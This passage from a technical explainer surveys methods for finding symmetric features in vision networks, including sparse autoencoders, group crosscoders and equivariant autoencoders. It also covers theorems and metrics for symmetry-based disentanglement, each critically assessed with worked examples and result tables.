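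Researchers also trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur direction that resembled those in InceptionV1. The architecture forces the copies to exist but doesn't determine what they detect, so the resemblance is reasonable evidence that InceptionV1's families of rotated features weren't an accident of one training run. However, the comparison relies on how the features look.

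### Features that do not match single units

Families are harder to find when one unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1 has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network can do this by giving each feature its own direction, almost perpendicular to the others.

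Features that share dimensions interfere with one another. If five features share a plane and their directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a false value of $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ for each of its neighbours. A nonlinear step can remove small false signals like this, and interference does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time. In small trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found that two dimensions held only the two most important of five features when all five were often active. Networks began to represent more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active.

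A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such directions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and the numbers $z_i(x)$, most of which are zero, are the *code* for the input.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Some of the new features responded to curves in orientations that no curve unit covered, so some of the gaps in the curve family appear only when looking at individual units. The autoencoders split one double-curve unit mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. As Gorton increased the pressure for sparse codes, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features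 strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error.

The number of curve features in a dictionary may not reflect the network, though. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains autoencoders on data lying on a circle and finds that the autoencoders can lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with more and more features, each active on a shorter arc. A larger dictionary might therefore fill any gap in the circle of orientations, whether or not the network has a separate detector there. The paper also warns that covering the circle this way could leave less of the dictionary for rarer features.

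### Group crosscoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't show which of its features are rotated copies of each other. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton includes the transformations in the training data in four steps.

1. Choose ten positions in an image where the layer responds strongly, avoiding the edges.
2. Rotate the image in 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, and do the same for its mirror image. This gives 32 versions.
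3. Record the layer's features at the matching position in every version, and stack the 32 lists into one long vector $y(x)$.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder to predict the whole stack from the features of the untransformed image alone.

The training loss is

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x}\Big(\|y(x) - \hat y(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big),$$

where $X$ is the training set and $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted stack. The second term favours codes with few active features. Each dictionary vector $d_i$ now has 32 blocks, one for each group element, and these blocks describe how the layer responds to the same feature in each version of the image.

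A smaller case shows what one can read from the blocks. Suppose a layer has one unit for horizontal lines and one for vertical lines, and the group consists of the four quarter-turns. A horizontal line gives the stack

$$(1,0 \mid 0,1 \mid 1,0 \mid 0,1),$$

and a vertical line gives

$$(0,1 \mid 1,0 \mid 0,1 \mid 1,0).$$

The two vectors are perpendicular, so ordinary cosine similarity would treat the features as unrelated. But moving the blocks of one vector along by one place produces the other. Gorton therefore takes the highest similarity over all group elements:

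$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G}\cos(d_i,\; g\,d_j).$$

A rotation $g$ shifts the blocks cyclically. A reflection swaps the rotated-image blocks with the mirrored-image blocks and reverses the direction in which they shift. In the example, $S_{ij} = 1$.

The blocks within a single vector show the feature's own symmetry. Each stack above repeats after two blocks, or 180 degrees. For the four edge detectors from the opening example, the stack would be $(1,0,0,0 \mid 0,1,0,0 \mid 0,0,1,0 \mid 0,0,0,1)$, which repeats only after a full turn. Gorton found the same difference in InceptionV1, where a line feature's blocks matched those eight steps away, while a curve feature's blocks matched again only after all 16 steps.

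When Gorton arranged the features by $S_{ij}$ on a two-dimensional map, they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already described. One cluster ranged from sharp corners to rounded notches. The clusters were clearer than those on a similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, that map used cosine similarity, which places rotated copies far apart, so the choice of similarity may explain part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would record how an ordinary autoencoder's features respond to the 32 versions and then take the same maximum. Gorton had tried a similar approach earlier but doesn't report the results. According to Gorton, the crosscoder's main advantage over that approach is that the heavy computation happens during training.

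The evidence covers one layer of one network and is largely visual, but it shows that a researcher can detect a feature's period without sorting units by hand. The method has practical drawbacks, because every dictionary vector grows with the size of the group and the dictionary still contains separate vectors for the same feature in different orientations.

### One subspace for all orientations

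Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the orientations together by replacing single dictionary directions with *blocks* of several directions. Their autoencoder selects a few blocks for each input but does not encourage sparsity within a block. Trained on InceptionV1, it learned a 16-dimensional block that was active for curves in every orientation.

As an artificial curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed path. Frequency 1 accounted for 59% of the variance along this path, frequency 2 for 18% and frequency 3 for 12%. A flexible enough subspace might show higher frequencies by chance, so Fel and colleagues also fed the block a signal with only frequency 1 and matched random noise. Frequencies 2 and 3 then accounted for about 0.04% of the variance each, so the higher frequencies come from the network.

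Fel and colleagues call the many separate curve features of sparse autoencoders an artefact of the method. That is plausible for the autoencoder features, because a dictionary can cover a circle with ever more directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that single features respond only to small regions of such shapes, and that only the group of features that covers a shape carries its geometry.

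The argument is weaker for the ten original units, because each has its own weights into the next layer. The two descriptions are also compatible. Ten shifted copies of one response curve trace a closed path in ten-dimensional space. The frequencies along that path are the irreducible parts of the rotation, just as the four edge detectors split into a constant, an alternating part and a plane.

Fel and colleagues suggest that frequency 2 also explains why some of the families found in 2020 repeat after 180 degrees of rotation. This explanation isn't needed for line detectors, since a line looks the same after that rotation.

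### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Ege Erdogan and Ana Lucic take another route in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They keep one direction per feature and learn how a transformation moves all the directions at once. Their starting point is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that a layer's activations are sparse sums of feature directions. They extend it to transformed inputs:

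$$f(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,d_i.$$

The code $z_i(x)$ stays the same when the input changes to $gx$, and the matrix $\rho(g)$ maps each direction to its new one. For example, the code for an image containing a teapot has the same "teapot" entry in all four orientations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need four entries, one for each direction the teapot's features can take.

Training has two independent parts, one of which learns matrices for the transformation. For quarter-turns, one matrix $M$ and its powers $M^p$ are enough. If the group also contains flips, a second matrix $R$ describes the flip, and the products $M^pR^q$ cover the whole group. In general, the method needs one matrix for each *generator*, regardless of the size of the group. The generators are a few elements that can be composed to produce all the others.

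The other part trains the autoencoder to give all transformed versions of an input the same code. This requires a *canonical* version of each input, such as the upright one. Erdogan and Lucic compare three losses.

- The canonical loss gives the autoencoder the features of a rotated image and asks it to reconstruct those of the upright image.
- The latent loss asks it to reconstruct only upright images, and penalises differences between the codes of upright and rotated ones.
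- The output loss also reconstructs upright images, but penalises differences between the two reconstructions.

Reconstructing the features of a rotated image means decoding the code into upright features and then multiplying them by the matrix for the rotation. The rotation has to be supplied separately because the code doesn't contain it.

### Artificial data with known features

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the correct features. They built 16-dimensional vectors as sums of 8, 16, 18 or 32 features, each active with a probability of one divided by the number of features. A fixed matrix moved all the features around an orbit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps. With 32 features and an orbit of four, an ordinary autoencoder has to learn up to 128 directions in 16 dimensions, while the equivariant version has to learn 32 directions and one matrix.

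As the number of features rose, the equivariant autoencoders recovered them more accurately than the ordinary autoencoders did and were better at detecting which features were active. They did so even though their reconstructions were worse, and even when the ordinary autoencoders had four times as many dictionary entries. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that the ordinary autoencoders learned directions that help reconstruct many inputs but match none of the true features.

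This test favours the equivariant method in two ways. First, the data satisfy the extended hypothesis exactly, because the researchers built them that way. Second, the recovery score compares the dictionary with the features in their canonical orientation. An ordinary autoencoder therefore scores poorly on a feature it has learned correctly but in another orientation, whereas the equivariant version learns the canonical orientation during training. The choice of canonical versions had only a modest effect. When they were chosen at random, the average cosine similarity between learned and true features was 0.73 to 0.88 for an orbit of four, slightly below the main results.

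### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

Erdogan and Lucic then studied five networks. Three received simple images with a shape in each quarter, one classified galaxies, and one processed microscope images of blood cells. The table shows how well the learned matrices predicted the features after quarter-turns. The identity column is based on assuming that the features don't change. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the identity's error the matrix removes.

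| Network | $R^2$ with learned matrix | $R^2$ with identity | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Shapes, fully connected autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Shapes, vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional encoder | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

On the shapes, the learned matrices explained over 97% of the variance in all three networks, for quarter-turns with and without flips. The result is most impressive for the two autoencoders, but the researchers had trained these on rotated or flipped copies of the same simple images. In the three pretrained networks, the features barely changed, and the matrix explained between about a third and two thirds of that change. The extended hypothesis is therefore a good approximation for small networks on simple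 images, but a rougher one for large networks on real images.

To test whether the learned features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the shapes. For the table below, the probes received reconstructions built from either one or 16 selected dictionary entries. The table shows F1 scores, which are 1 if the probe finds every positive case and raises no false alarms. The scores are averages over the three networks for quarter-turns, with at most four entries active per image. Each column gives the best result among several autoencoders of that kind.

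| Question | Ordinary, 1 entry | Equivariant, 1 entry | Ordinary, 16 entries | Equivariant, 16 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The best equivariant autoencoder did better in 79 of 80 such comparisons, across both groups, two levels of sparsity and five numbers of entries. However, the large gain for orientation is probably due to the experimenter supplying the rotation. The equivariant code is the same for every rotation, so its reconstruction shows the orientation only because the experimenter has multiplied it by the matrix for the known rotation. The ordinary autoencoders were not given this information. Detecting whether a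 shape is present at all is a cleaner comparison, and the gain there is smaller but still clear.

The galaxy and cell experiments avoid this problem because their probes used only the codes and the classes don't depend on orientation. The galaxy data contain 10,000 images in four classes, and the cell data contain 41,906 images of 18 cell types. Equivariant autoencoders gave the best probes on both. On the galaxies, these probes matched ones trained on the network's full activations once they could use enough code entries. Of the three losses, the latent loss gave the weakest probes on galaxies and the strongest on cells.

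It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better features and how much from invariance alone. Averaging an ordinary autoencoder's code over the rotated copies of each image would also make the code invariant. Erdogan and Lucic don't compare against this baseline, which might close part of the gap.

### Reconstruction as a measure of quality

The equivariant versions had worse reconstruction than the ordinary ones on the artificial data, the galaxies and the cells, and on the vision transformer for shapes. On the two small shape networks, their reconstruction tended to be better. These results show that better reconstruction doesn't always mean greater usefulness, but they don't show that poor reconstruction is a good sign.

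Part of the gap on real images may come from the matrices rather than the dictionary. Even a perfect reconstruction of the upright features would leave an error of about 6% of the variance for rotated galaxies and 12% for rotated cells, because the matrix doesn't predict exactly how rotation changes the features. An autoencoder with a good dictionary could therefore still have a higher reconstruction error than others.

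There is also a mathematical reason not to judge features by reconstruction alone. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers a linear autoencoder whose dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If $W$ is the matrix of these directions and $Q$ is any orthogonal matrix, then replacing $W$ with $WQ$ leaves every reconstruction unchanged:

$$WQ(WQ)^{\mathsf T} = WQQ^{\mathsf T}W^{\mathsf T} = WW^{\mathsf T}.$$

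$Q$ does change the codes. If it turns a pair of directions by 45 degrees, the code $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ up to signs, so a signal that was in one entry is now spread over two. A probe that uses all the entries performs exactly as before, but one that uses a single entry may do much worse. Encouraging sparsity removes some of the freedom to choose $Q$, because it favours codes with fewer nonzero entries, such as $(1, 0)$. With symmetric data it may not remove enough, since the same set of directions has to represent many orientations.

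Reconstruction is still useful as a minimum standard. Fel and colleagues gradually degraded the features of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and measured its performance on three tasks. Classifying images and labelling image regions hardly suffered until $R^2$ fell below about 0.8, but estimating depth needed about 0.9. They also found that reconstruction improved whenever they enlarged the dictionary, the blocks or the number of active blocks, so the largest autoencoder would always score best. It therefore makes sense to require enough reconstruction accuracy for the task and then compare autoencoders in other ways.

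The choice of probe questions also determines which features count as useful. Questions that ignore orientation favor invariant codes, so an autoencoder meant to explain how a network tracks orientation should be tested on questions that depend on orientation. Erdogan and Lucic use probes only to compare autoencoders with each other, since probes on the raw activations often do better.

### Choosing the group beforehand

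Researchers must choose a group before training a group crosscoder or an equivariant autoencoder. A crosscoder trained on rotations can't match features that differ only in hue, or the features for long and short dog snouts that Olah and colleagues noticed by looking. This is a serious limitation when the goal is to discover unexpected structure. It matters less for images of galaxies or microscope images of cells, because scientists already know that the orientation of these images carries no information about their class.

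A badly chosen group can also damage the features. Suppose the data contain the digits 6 and 9 and the group includes half-turns. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the canonical loss would train the autoencoder to turn the same image into an upright 6 sometimes and an upright 9 at other times. The researcher could choose one canonical digit for the whole orbit, but 6s and 9s would then have the same code.

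Learning the group from data would avoid having to choose it in advance, but Erdogan and Lucic argue that existing methods don't scale to layers with thousands of dimensions. A network that outputs a full matrix for each group element would need far too many parameters. Their experiments use at most two generators, and they leave larger and continuous groups to future work. An earlier version of the project, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes autoencoders that adapt to how equivariant the network is. This makes it less harmful to assume too much symmetry, but the researcher still has to specify the transformations.

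Fel and colleagues trained their block dictionary on DINOv3 without choosing a transformation in advance. They then rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun around them, and ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the light. Across all twelve models, one block tracked the object's brightness and another tracked its shadow. The researchers still needed a transformation to interpret the blocks, but they could try several without retraining the dictionary. However, the method lacks the checks that a group provides. Each block collects directions that tend to be active together, and training does not require two changes in succession to have the same effect as their composition.

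## Testing and training for disentanglement

Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement, but their definition doesn't include a procedure for training an encoder to meet it or for testing whether an existing encoder does. Two theorems show why both tasks need some information besides the images.

### Different factors behind the same images

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved the better-known theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). To see the idea, suppose a program draws images from two independent numbers, $z_1$ for an object's size and $z_2$ for its brightness. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

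$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Rotating the plane of $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 45 degrees gives new coordinates $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. The joint distribution of $z_1$ and $z_2$ looks the same in every direction, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are also independent and normally distributed. A second program could sample $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, convert them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draw the same images equally often. But changing $z_1'$ alone changes both size and brightness, so features that separate size from brightness are entangled with respect to the second program. Nobody can tell from the images which program drew them.

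The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, and it gives infinitely many alternative programs. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that changing one of the original factors changes all the new ones in each of these programs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited images, where simple supervised methods would eventually succeed.

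However, the theorem applies to arbitrary data and doesn't account for the structure of real images. According to the commentary, some models may naturally learn the usual factors. Their success would then depend on a match between the model and the data, so it may not carry over to another dataset.

Pairs of images related by a transformation provide the missing information. If a researcher gives an encoder pairs that differ only in size, the two programs are no longer equivalent, because a change in size alters one of the first program's numbers but both of the second's.

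### Why still images don't determine the symmetries

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) prove a second limit in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, which is that still images alone don't determine how the group should act on the features. Suppose an agent can step an object's colour through a cycle. In one world the order is red, green, blue, and in another it is red, blue, green. Both worlds have the same states and group, $C_3$, and can produce the same still images. But a step from red leads to green in the first world and to blue in the second, so a feature action that is right for one is wrong for the other. To tell the worlds apart, the agent has to observe *transitions*, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

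For three colours, their formula gives at least five alternative worlds, but there is only one, because starting the same cycle at a different colour doesn't change the cyclic order. One alternative is enough for the argument, though, and the number grows quickly with more colours. Twelve colours have $11!$, or about 40 million, cyclic orders.

The theorem is mainly about the feature action, and the same encoder may still work in both worlds. If red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart on a circle, a step rotates the circle one way in the first world and the other way in the second. With four colours, the encoder itself can be wrong for the linear version of the definition. Suppose colours 1 to 4 lie 90 degrees apart in order, but repeated steps go from 1 to 3 to 2 to 4 and back to 1. Colours 1 and 3 have opposite feature vectors, so any matrix sends them to opposite vectors. But the step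 sends them to colours 3 and 2, whose vectors are perpendicular, so no matrix can represent it.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested two ways of learning from transitions in a simplified grid world, where a ball moves left, right, up or down and reappears at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid. In the first, they trained a variant of CCI-VAE on still images, and the model learned two features proportional to the ball's position. They then trained a separate network on transitions to predict how each action changes these features. This second network learned the wrap-around correctly, so the two networks together satisfied the general definition.

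The linear version needs four features, two for each direction. CCI-VAE used only two when given four, which motivated Forward-VAE, a model that learns the encoder and a $4 \times 4$ matrix for each action together. Its loss adds the prediction error $\|A z_t - z_{t+1}\|^2$ to the usual terms for reconstructing images. The learned matrices were close to exact rotations, with a mean squared difference on the order of $10^{-4}$.

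The researchers imposed Forward-VAE's split into two parts by fixing most entries of the matrices in advance, leaving one $2 \times 2$ block for horizontal moves and another for vertical ones. When they let the network learn all the entries, the features still changed linearly but were no longer disentangled.

(Their proof that two features can't be enough has a small gap. On a grid with an even number of rows and columns, the features $(-1)^x$ and $(-1)^y$ change sign with each step in their own direction, which is linear and disentangled. But they record only whether each coordinate is odd or even.)

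They also tested whether such features are useful by training a classifier to identify which action led from one state to the next. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, every encoder they compared reached 100% accuracy. The linear features did best when the classifier was simple, and the two-feature version did best when data were scarce. They describe the advantage as not very substantial and attribute this to the task's simplicity.

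A method can often infer some of the order of states from still images, because neighbouring positions look alike. To prevent this, *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) replaced each picture of the ball with a list of zeros and a single 1 marking its position, so that every pair of states is equally different. Two methods trained on still observations had arranged the positions in a grid when given pictures, though they missed the wrap-around, but they found no structure when given lists. A method trained on transitions recovered the full doughnut-shaped arrangement in both cases.

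### Supplying the size of each transformation

Training methods differ in how much information about the transformations the researcher supplies. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2017) supply nearly all of this information in *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks*. Each training example contains an image, a transformed copy and the exact size of the change, such as 30 degrees for a rotation. An encoder computes the features of the first image, a fixed matrix rotates them by the corresponding angle, and a decoder is trained to produce the transformed copy from the rotated features. The network learns only to map images to features and features back to images.

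The experiment on handwritten digits used 510 features, arranged as 255 pairs. A third of the pairs rotate when the digit rotates, a third when it stretches horizontally and a third when it stretches vertically. Stretching isn't periodic, so the range of stretches maps onto half a circle.

The method can put rotation and stretching in separate blocks because it stretches each digit along the digit's own upright axes, which turn with the digit. Widening a 7 and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it and then widening it along its tilted axis. Stretching the picture horizontally doesn't commute with rotating it, which seems to rule out separate blocks. Whether a split is possible can therefore depend on the choice of parameters.

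The features also helped with recognition. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of pairs or the inner products between pairs that rotate together. A classifier that used these invariants misread 2.14% of rotated digits, compared with 3.50% for an ordinary convolutional network trained on additional rotated copies. The best network designed for rotation misread 1.16%.

Worrall and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 artificial faces, each from 240 viewpoints and under varying light. Given one picture of a new face, the network could redraw it with the head turned or the light moved. Relit faces still looked realistic beyond the training range, but turning the head too far distorted the nose and chin. On photographs of real people, the network matched pose, skin tone and lighting only crudely. The method can't handle mirroring, because the features have to change smoothly with the transformation.

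*Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* (Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher, 2024) extends this approach to pictures in which only part of the scene changes. The method divides the features into a part that the group acts on and a part that stays fixed. For example, a digit may rotate behind a fixed white square that hides some of it. No rule for pixels can describe this change, because the hidden part of the digit isn't in the first image. But a rule for the features can work if the encoder infers the whole digit.

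Their experiments go beyond artificial pictures. In one, they changed the contrast of the brain, but not the skull or neck, in scans from 1,113 people. In another, they rendered airplanes in random orientations against photographs of skies. Their method predicted the transformed images more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

Two details limit what these results show about the features. For the airplanes, the decoder also receives details directly from early layers of the encoder, and these details bypass the group action. Image quality therefore doesn't depend only on equivariance, although on a similar dataset the objects still had the right orientation without these connections. Also, when Jin and colleagues exchanged the fixed parts of two images, the sky changed but the airplane's shape stayed with its orientation. The split thus separates the object from the background,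 but not the object's pose from its shape.

### Learning the matrices from actions

Quessard and colleagues give their method less information. It receives sequences of images and the name of the action between each image and the next, but no description of what the actions do. Each action has its own matrix, which is a product of rotations in the planes spanned by pairs of features. With four features there are six such planes, so the method learns six angles for each matrix. The network encodes the first image, multiplies its features by the matrices for the next few actions, and decodes the result after each one. Training reduces the difference between these predictions and the real images.

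This makes the features equivariant but not disentangled, since a matrix can mix all four features. To encourage a split, they penalise each action $a$ for using more than one plane:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \sum_a \Big(\sum_{i<j} |\theta^a_{ij}|^2 - \max_{i<j} |\theta^a_{ij}|^2\Big).$$

Here $\theta^a_{ij}$ is the angle by which action $a$ rotates the plane of features $i$ and $j$. On a $10 \times 10$ grid with wrap-around, training with the penalty reduced this quantity to 0.00012, compared with 0.32 without it. With the penalty, vertical steps rotated one plane by 36 degrees and horizontal steps rotated another by the same amount.

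They also trained a network on images of a teapot, using a single sequence of 1,000 random actions. Six actions turned the teapot by 72 degrees about one of three axes, and two changed the background colour. The network represented the turns with three features and the colour with two. It kept the three axes together, as the definition requires.

The solution with the lowest loss gives each kind of move its own plane, so the decomposition the method finds depends on the actions available to the agent. As with the diagonal steps discussed earlier, this need not be the usual decomposition, and someone still has to choose suitable actions.

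The Homomorphism Autoencoder removes part of this dependence. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, let the agent move in any direction and describe each move only by a list of 50 numbers, which a fixed random network computes from the true shift. A second network learns to turn these numbers into a matrix $\rho(g)$. The training loss includes the error of the predicted features after one step,

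$$\|h(o_2) - \rho(g_1)\,h(o_1)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the encoder and the action $g_1$ leads from observation $o_1$ to $o_2$.

This loss is trivially zero if the encoder outputs the same vector for every image and every $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. Predicting two steps doesn't prevent this, because applying the identity twice also leaves the vector unchanged. Keurti and colleagues rule it out by also requiring a decoder to reconstruct the images. No decoder can turn identical features into different images, so the encoder has to be one-to-one.

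The two-step loss has a different purpose, which is to make the matrices compose. Suppose $g_1$ leads from $o_1$ to $o_2$ and $g_2$ leads from $o_2$ to $o_3$. Predicting two steps correctly means that

$$\rho(g_2)\,\rho(g_1)\,h(o_1) = h(o_3).$$

The single action $g_2g_1$ takes $o_1$ directly to $o_3$, so a correct prediction for it means that $\rho(g_2g_1)\,h(o_1) = h(o_3)$. If this and the two-step equation $\rho(g_2)\rho(g_1)\,h(o_1) = h(o_3)$ hold for every image $o_1$, then $\rho(g_2)\rho(g_1) = \rho(g_2g_1)$ on the space that the features span, which is the product rule for a linear group representation.

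The two-step loss directly penalises small one-step errors that can build up when one applies several matrices in a row. Perfect one-step predictions would make this loss unnecessary, because if $\rho(g_1)$ takes $h(o_1)$ exactly to $h(o_2)$ and $\rho(g_2)$ takes $h(o_2)$ exactly to $h(o_3)$, then their product takes $h(o_1)$ to $h(o_3)$. But training never brings the one-step error to exactly zero.

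To obtain a split, Keurti and colleagues added a penalty that favours block-diagonal matrices. They tested the method with eight features on a heart shape that shifts with wrap-around. Four features formed two planes, one for each direction of shift, and the matrices left the other four unchanged. With three shapes, position again took up four features, and shape varied along a single direction in the remaining four.

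Blocks alone don't guarantee disentanglement, because each block may still respond to several factors. For example, the features $(\omega^{x+y}, \omega^{x+2y})$, where $\omega$ is one step around the circle as before, determine the position and have matrices with two separate blocks. But horizontal and vertical steps each rotate both planes. Training found the usual split in the experiments, but there is no proof that it always will.

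The most demanding test used images of a three-dimensional rabbit, which turned by at most 0.5 radians (29 degrees) about each axis per step. The learned matrices had one block of size 3 and one of size 5, which match two irreducible representations of the rotation group. The smaller block alone could not record the rabbit's full orientation, because rotating a three-dimensional vector about its own direction leaves it unchanged. After training on two-step sequences, the network predicted 128-step sequences with low error. When the actions also changed the rabbit's hue, the network separated the colour change from the rotations.

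### Checking the split in an existing encoder

Researchers who study an existing network can't add terms to its training loss, but they can test for a split using the transformations they have chosen. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ come from different factors of the group. If each factor changes only its own subspace of the features, the effects of the two transformations simply add up:

$$f(g_1g_2x) - f(x) = \big[f(g_1x) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(g_2x) - f(x)\big].$$

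This needs only the features of four images and no fitted map. The condition holds for the general definition as well as the linear one, as long as the parts are subspaces.

The layer from the earlier example with one unit for each combination of column and colour fails this test. A step to the right switches off the active unit and switches on another, and so does a step in colour. Each step alone lowers the original unit by 1, so if the changes added up, taking both steps would lower it from 1 to −1, but it falls only to 0. With separate circles for column and colour, the changes affect different features and add up exactly.

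An encoder can pass this test without having a feature action, so three more checks are necessary. Suppose an encoder adds the two circles together, so that its only feature is the complex number $\omega^x + \omega^c$ for column $x$ and colour $c$. It passes the test because the changes add up. But column 2 with colour 3 has the same feature as column 3 with colour 2, and moving both inputs one step to the right gives different features, so the encoder has no feature action.

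- The directions in which one factor moves the features should not overlap with those of another factor. In the example, both factors use the same plane.
- Each factor should have a feature action, which one can test with a fitted map or one of the measures described earlier. For the linear version, the fitted maps must be linear.
- The features should respond to every factor, because an encoder with constant output passes all the other tests.

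None of these conditions will hold exactly in a real layer. One can divide the length of the mismatch in the equation by the length of the changes, and average this ratio over many images. A small average means that the factors hardly interact.

### Undoing the transformation and measuring the spread

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues combine several of these requirements into one score in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*. Suppose every image in a dataset comes from one base image by a known transformation, so that $x_n = g_n x_0$. If the encoder is equivariant, undoing $g_n$ in feature space should bring every image to the same point, the features of $x_0$. The score is the average squared distance from the mean of these points:

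$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \big\|\rho(g_n)^{-1}h(x_n) - M\big\|^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \rho(g_n)^{-1}h(x_n).$$

The full definition uses the disentangled linear group representation $\rho$ that gives the smallest score, and it scales the features so that shrinking them all doesn't lower the score.

If the encoder maps four orientations of an object to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, rotating each point back by its own angle always gives $(1,0)$. The spread is then zero, which is a perfect score.

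Now suppose the encoder instead represents the orientation as a position on a line:

| Orientation | Features | After undoing the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | $(-3, 0)$ | $(-3, 0)$ |
| 90° | $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| 180° | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| 270° | $(3, 0)$ | $(0, 3)$ |

The mean of the points in the last column is $(-1, 1)$, and their average squared distance from it is 3. The original features have an average squared length of 5, so the scaled score is $3/5 = 0.6$. Rotations at other frequencies don't give a lower score. This encoder distinguishes all four orientations and satisfies the general definition, but the score tests only the linear definition.

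In practice, nobody knows in advance which features belong to which factor. Tonnaer and colleagues therefore score each factor separately. They subtract the average over that factor's transformations, find the two directions in which the remaining features vary most, and try every whole-number frequency from −10 to 10. The final score is the average over the factors.

This shortcut can miss two serious problems. It doesn't check whether two factors use the same plane, so an encoder with the single feature $\omega^x + \omega^c$ gets a perfect score. Subtracting the average over columns leaves only $\omega^x$, and subtracting the average over colours leaves only $\omega^c$. An encoder with constant output also gets a perfect score, because there is nothing left to spread out. Neither problem is likely in networks that have to reconstruct their images, but both matter for other encoders.

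### Scores of standard and specialised methods

Tonnaer and colleagues used five datasets. Three combine two cyclic factors with 64 steps each: a white square that moves in two directions, an arrow that changes direction and hue, and a rendered airplane that turns and changes colour. The other two show objects that only turn: 626 rendered airplanes in one, and 100 real objects photographed on a turntable in the other.

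The table gives average scores over ten training runs, and lower is better. The standard methods are six kinds of variational autoencoder. These networks compress and reconstruct images, and researchers often use them for disentanglement without labels. The last column is for Tonnaer and colleagues' own method. The published scores for data with two factors go up to 1.9, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.6 in the example.

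| Dataset | Six standard methods | Quessard and colleagues | Tonnaer and colleagues, with full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving square | 0.63–1.91 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | 1.01–1.62 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Coloured airplane | 1.29–1.48 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Many airplanes | 0.28–0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Turntable photographs | 0.41–0.58 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

None of the standard methods came close to linear disentanglement, even when they did well on older scores. On the coloured airplane, the standard method β-VAE reached 0.997 out of 1 on an older score but 1.48 on the new one. Some older scores have the opposite fault. Two of them reward encoders that use a single feature for each factor, and they stayed at or below 0.03 for every method, including the one with nearly perfect linear disentanglement. A cyclic factor needs at least two features, so these scores penalise encoders that represent it correctly.

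The method in the last column has a large advantage because its training loss is a version of the score itself. The researcher supplies the group, the matrices and a circle for each cyclic factor, as well as labels giving the transformation between pairs of images. With the circles but no labels, the method scored 0.75 on the moving square and 1.63 on the arrow, no better than the standard methods. But it doesn't need labels for every image. On the first three datasets, scores were consistently good once between an eighth and three eighths of the images belonged to a labelled pair. Fifty sequences of 100 consecutive actions also worked well.

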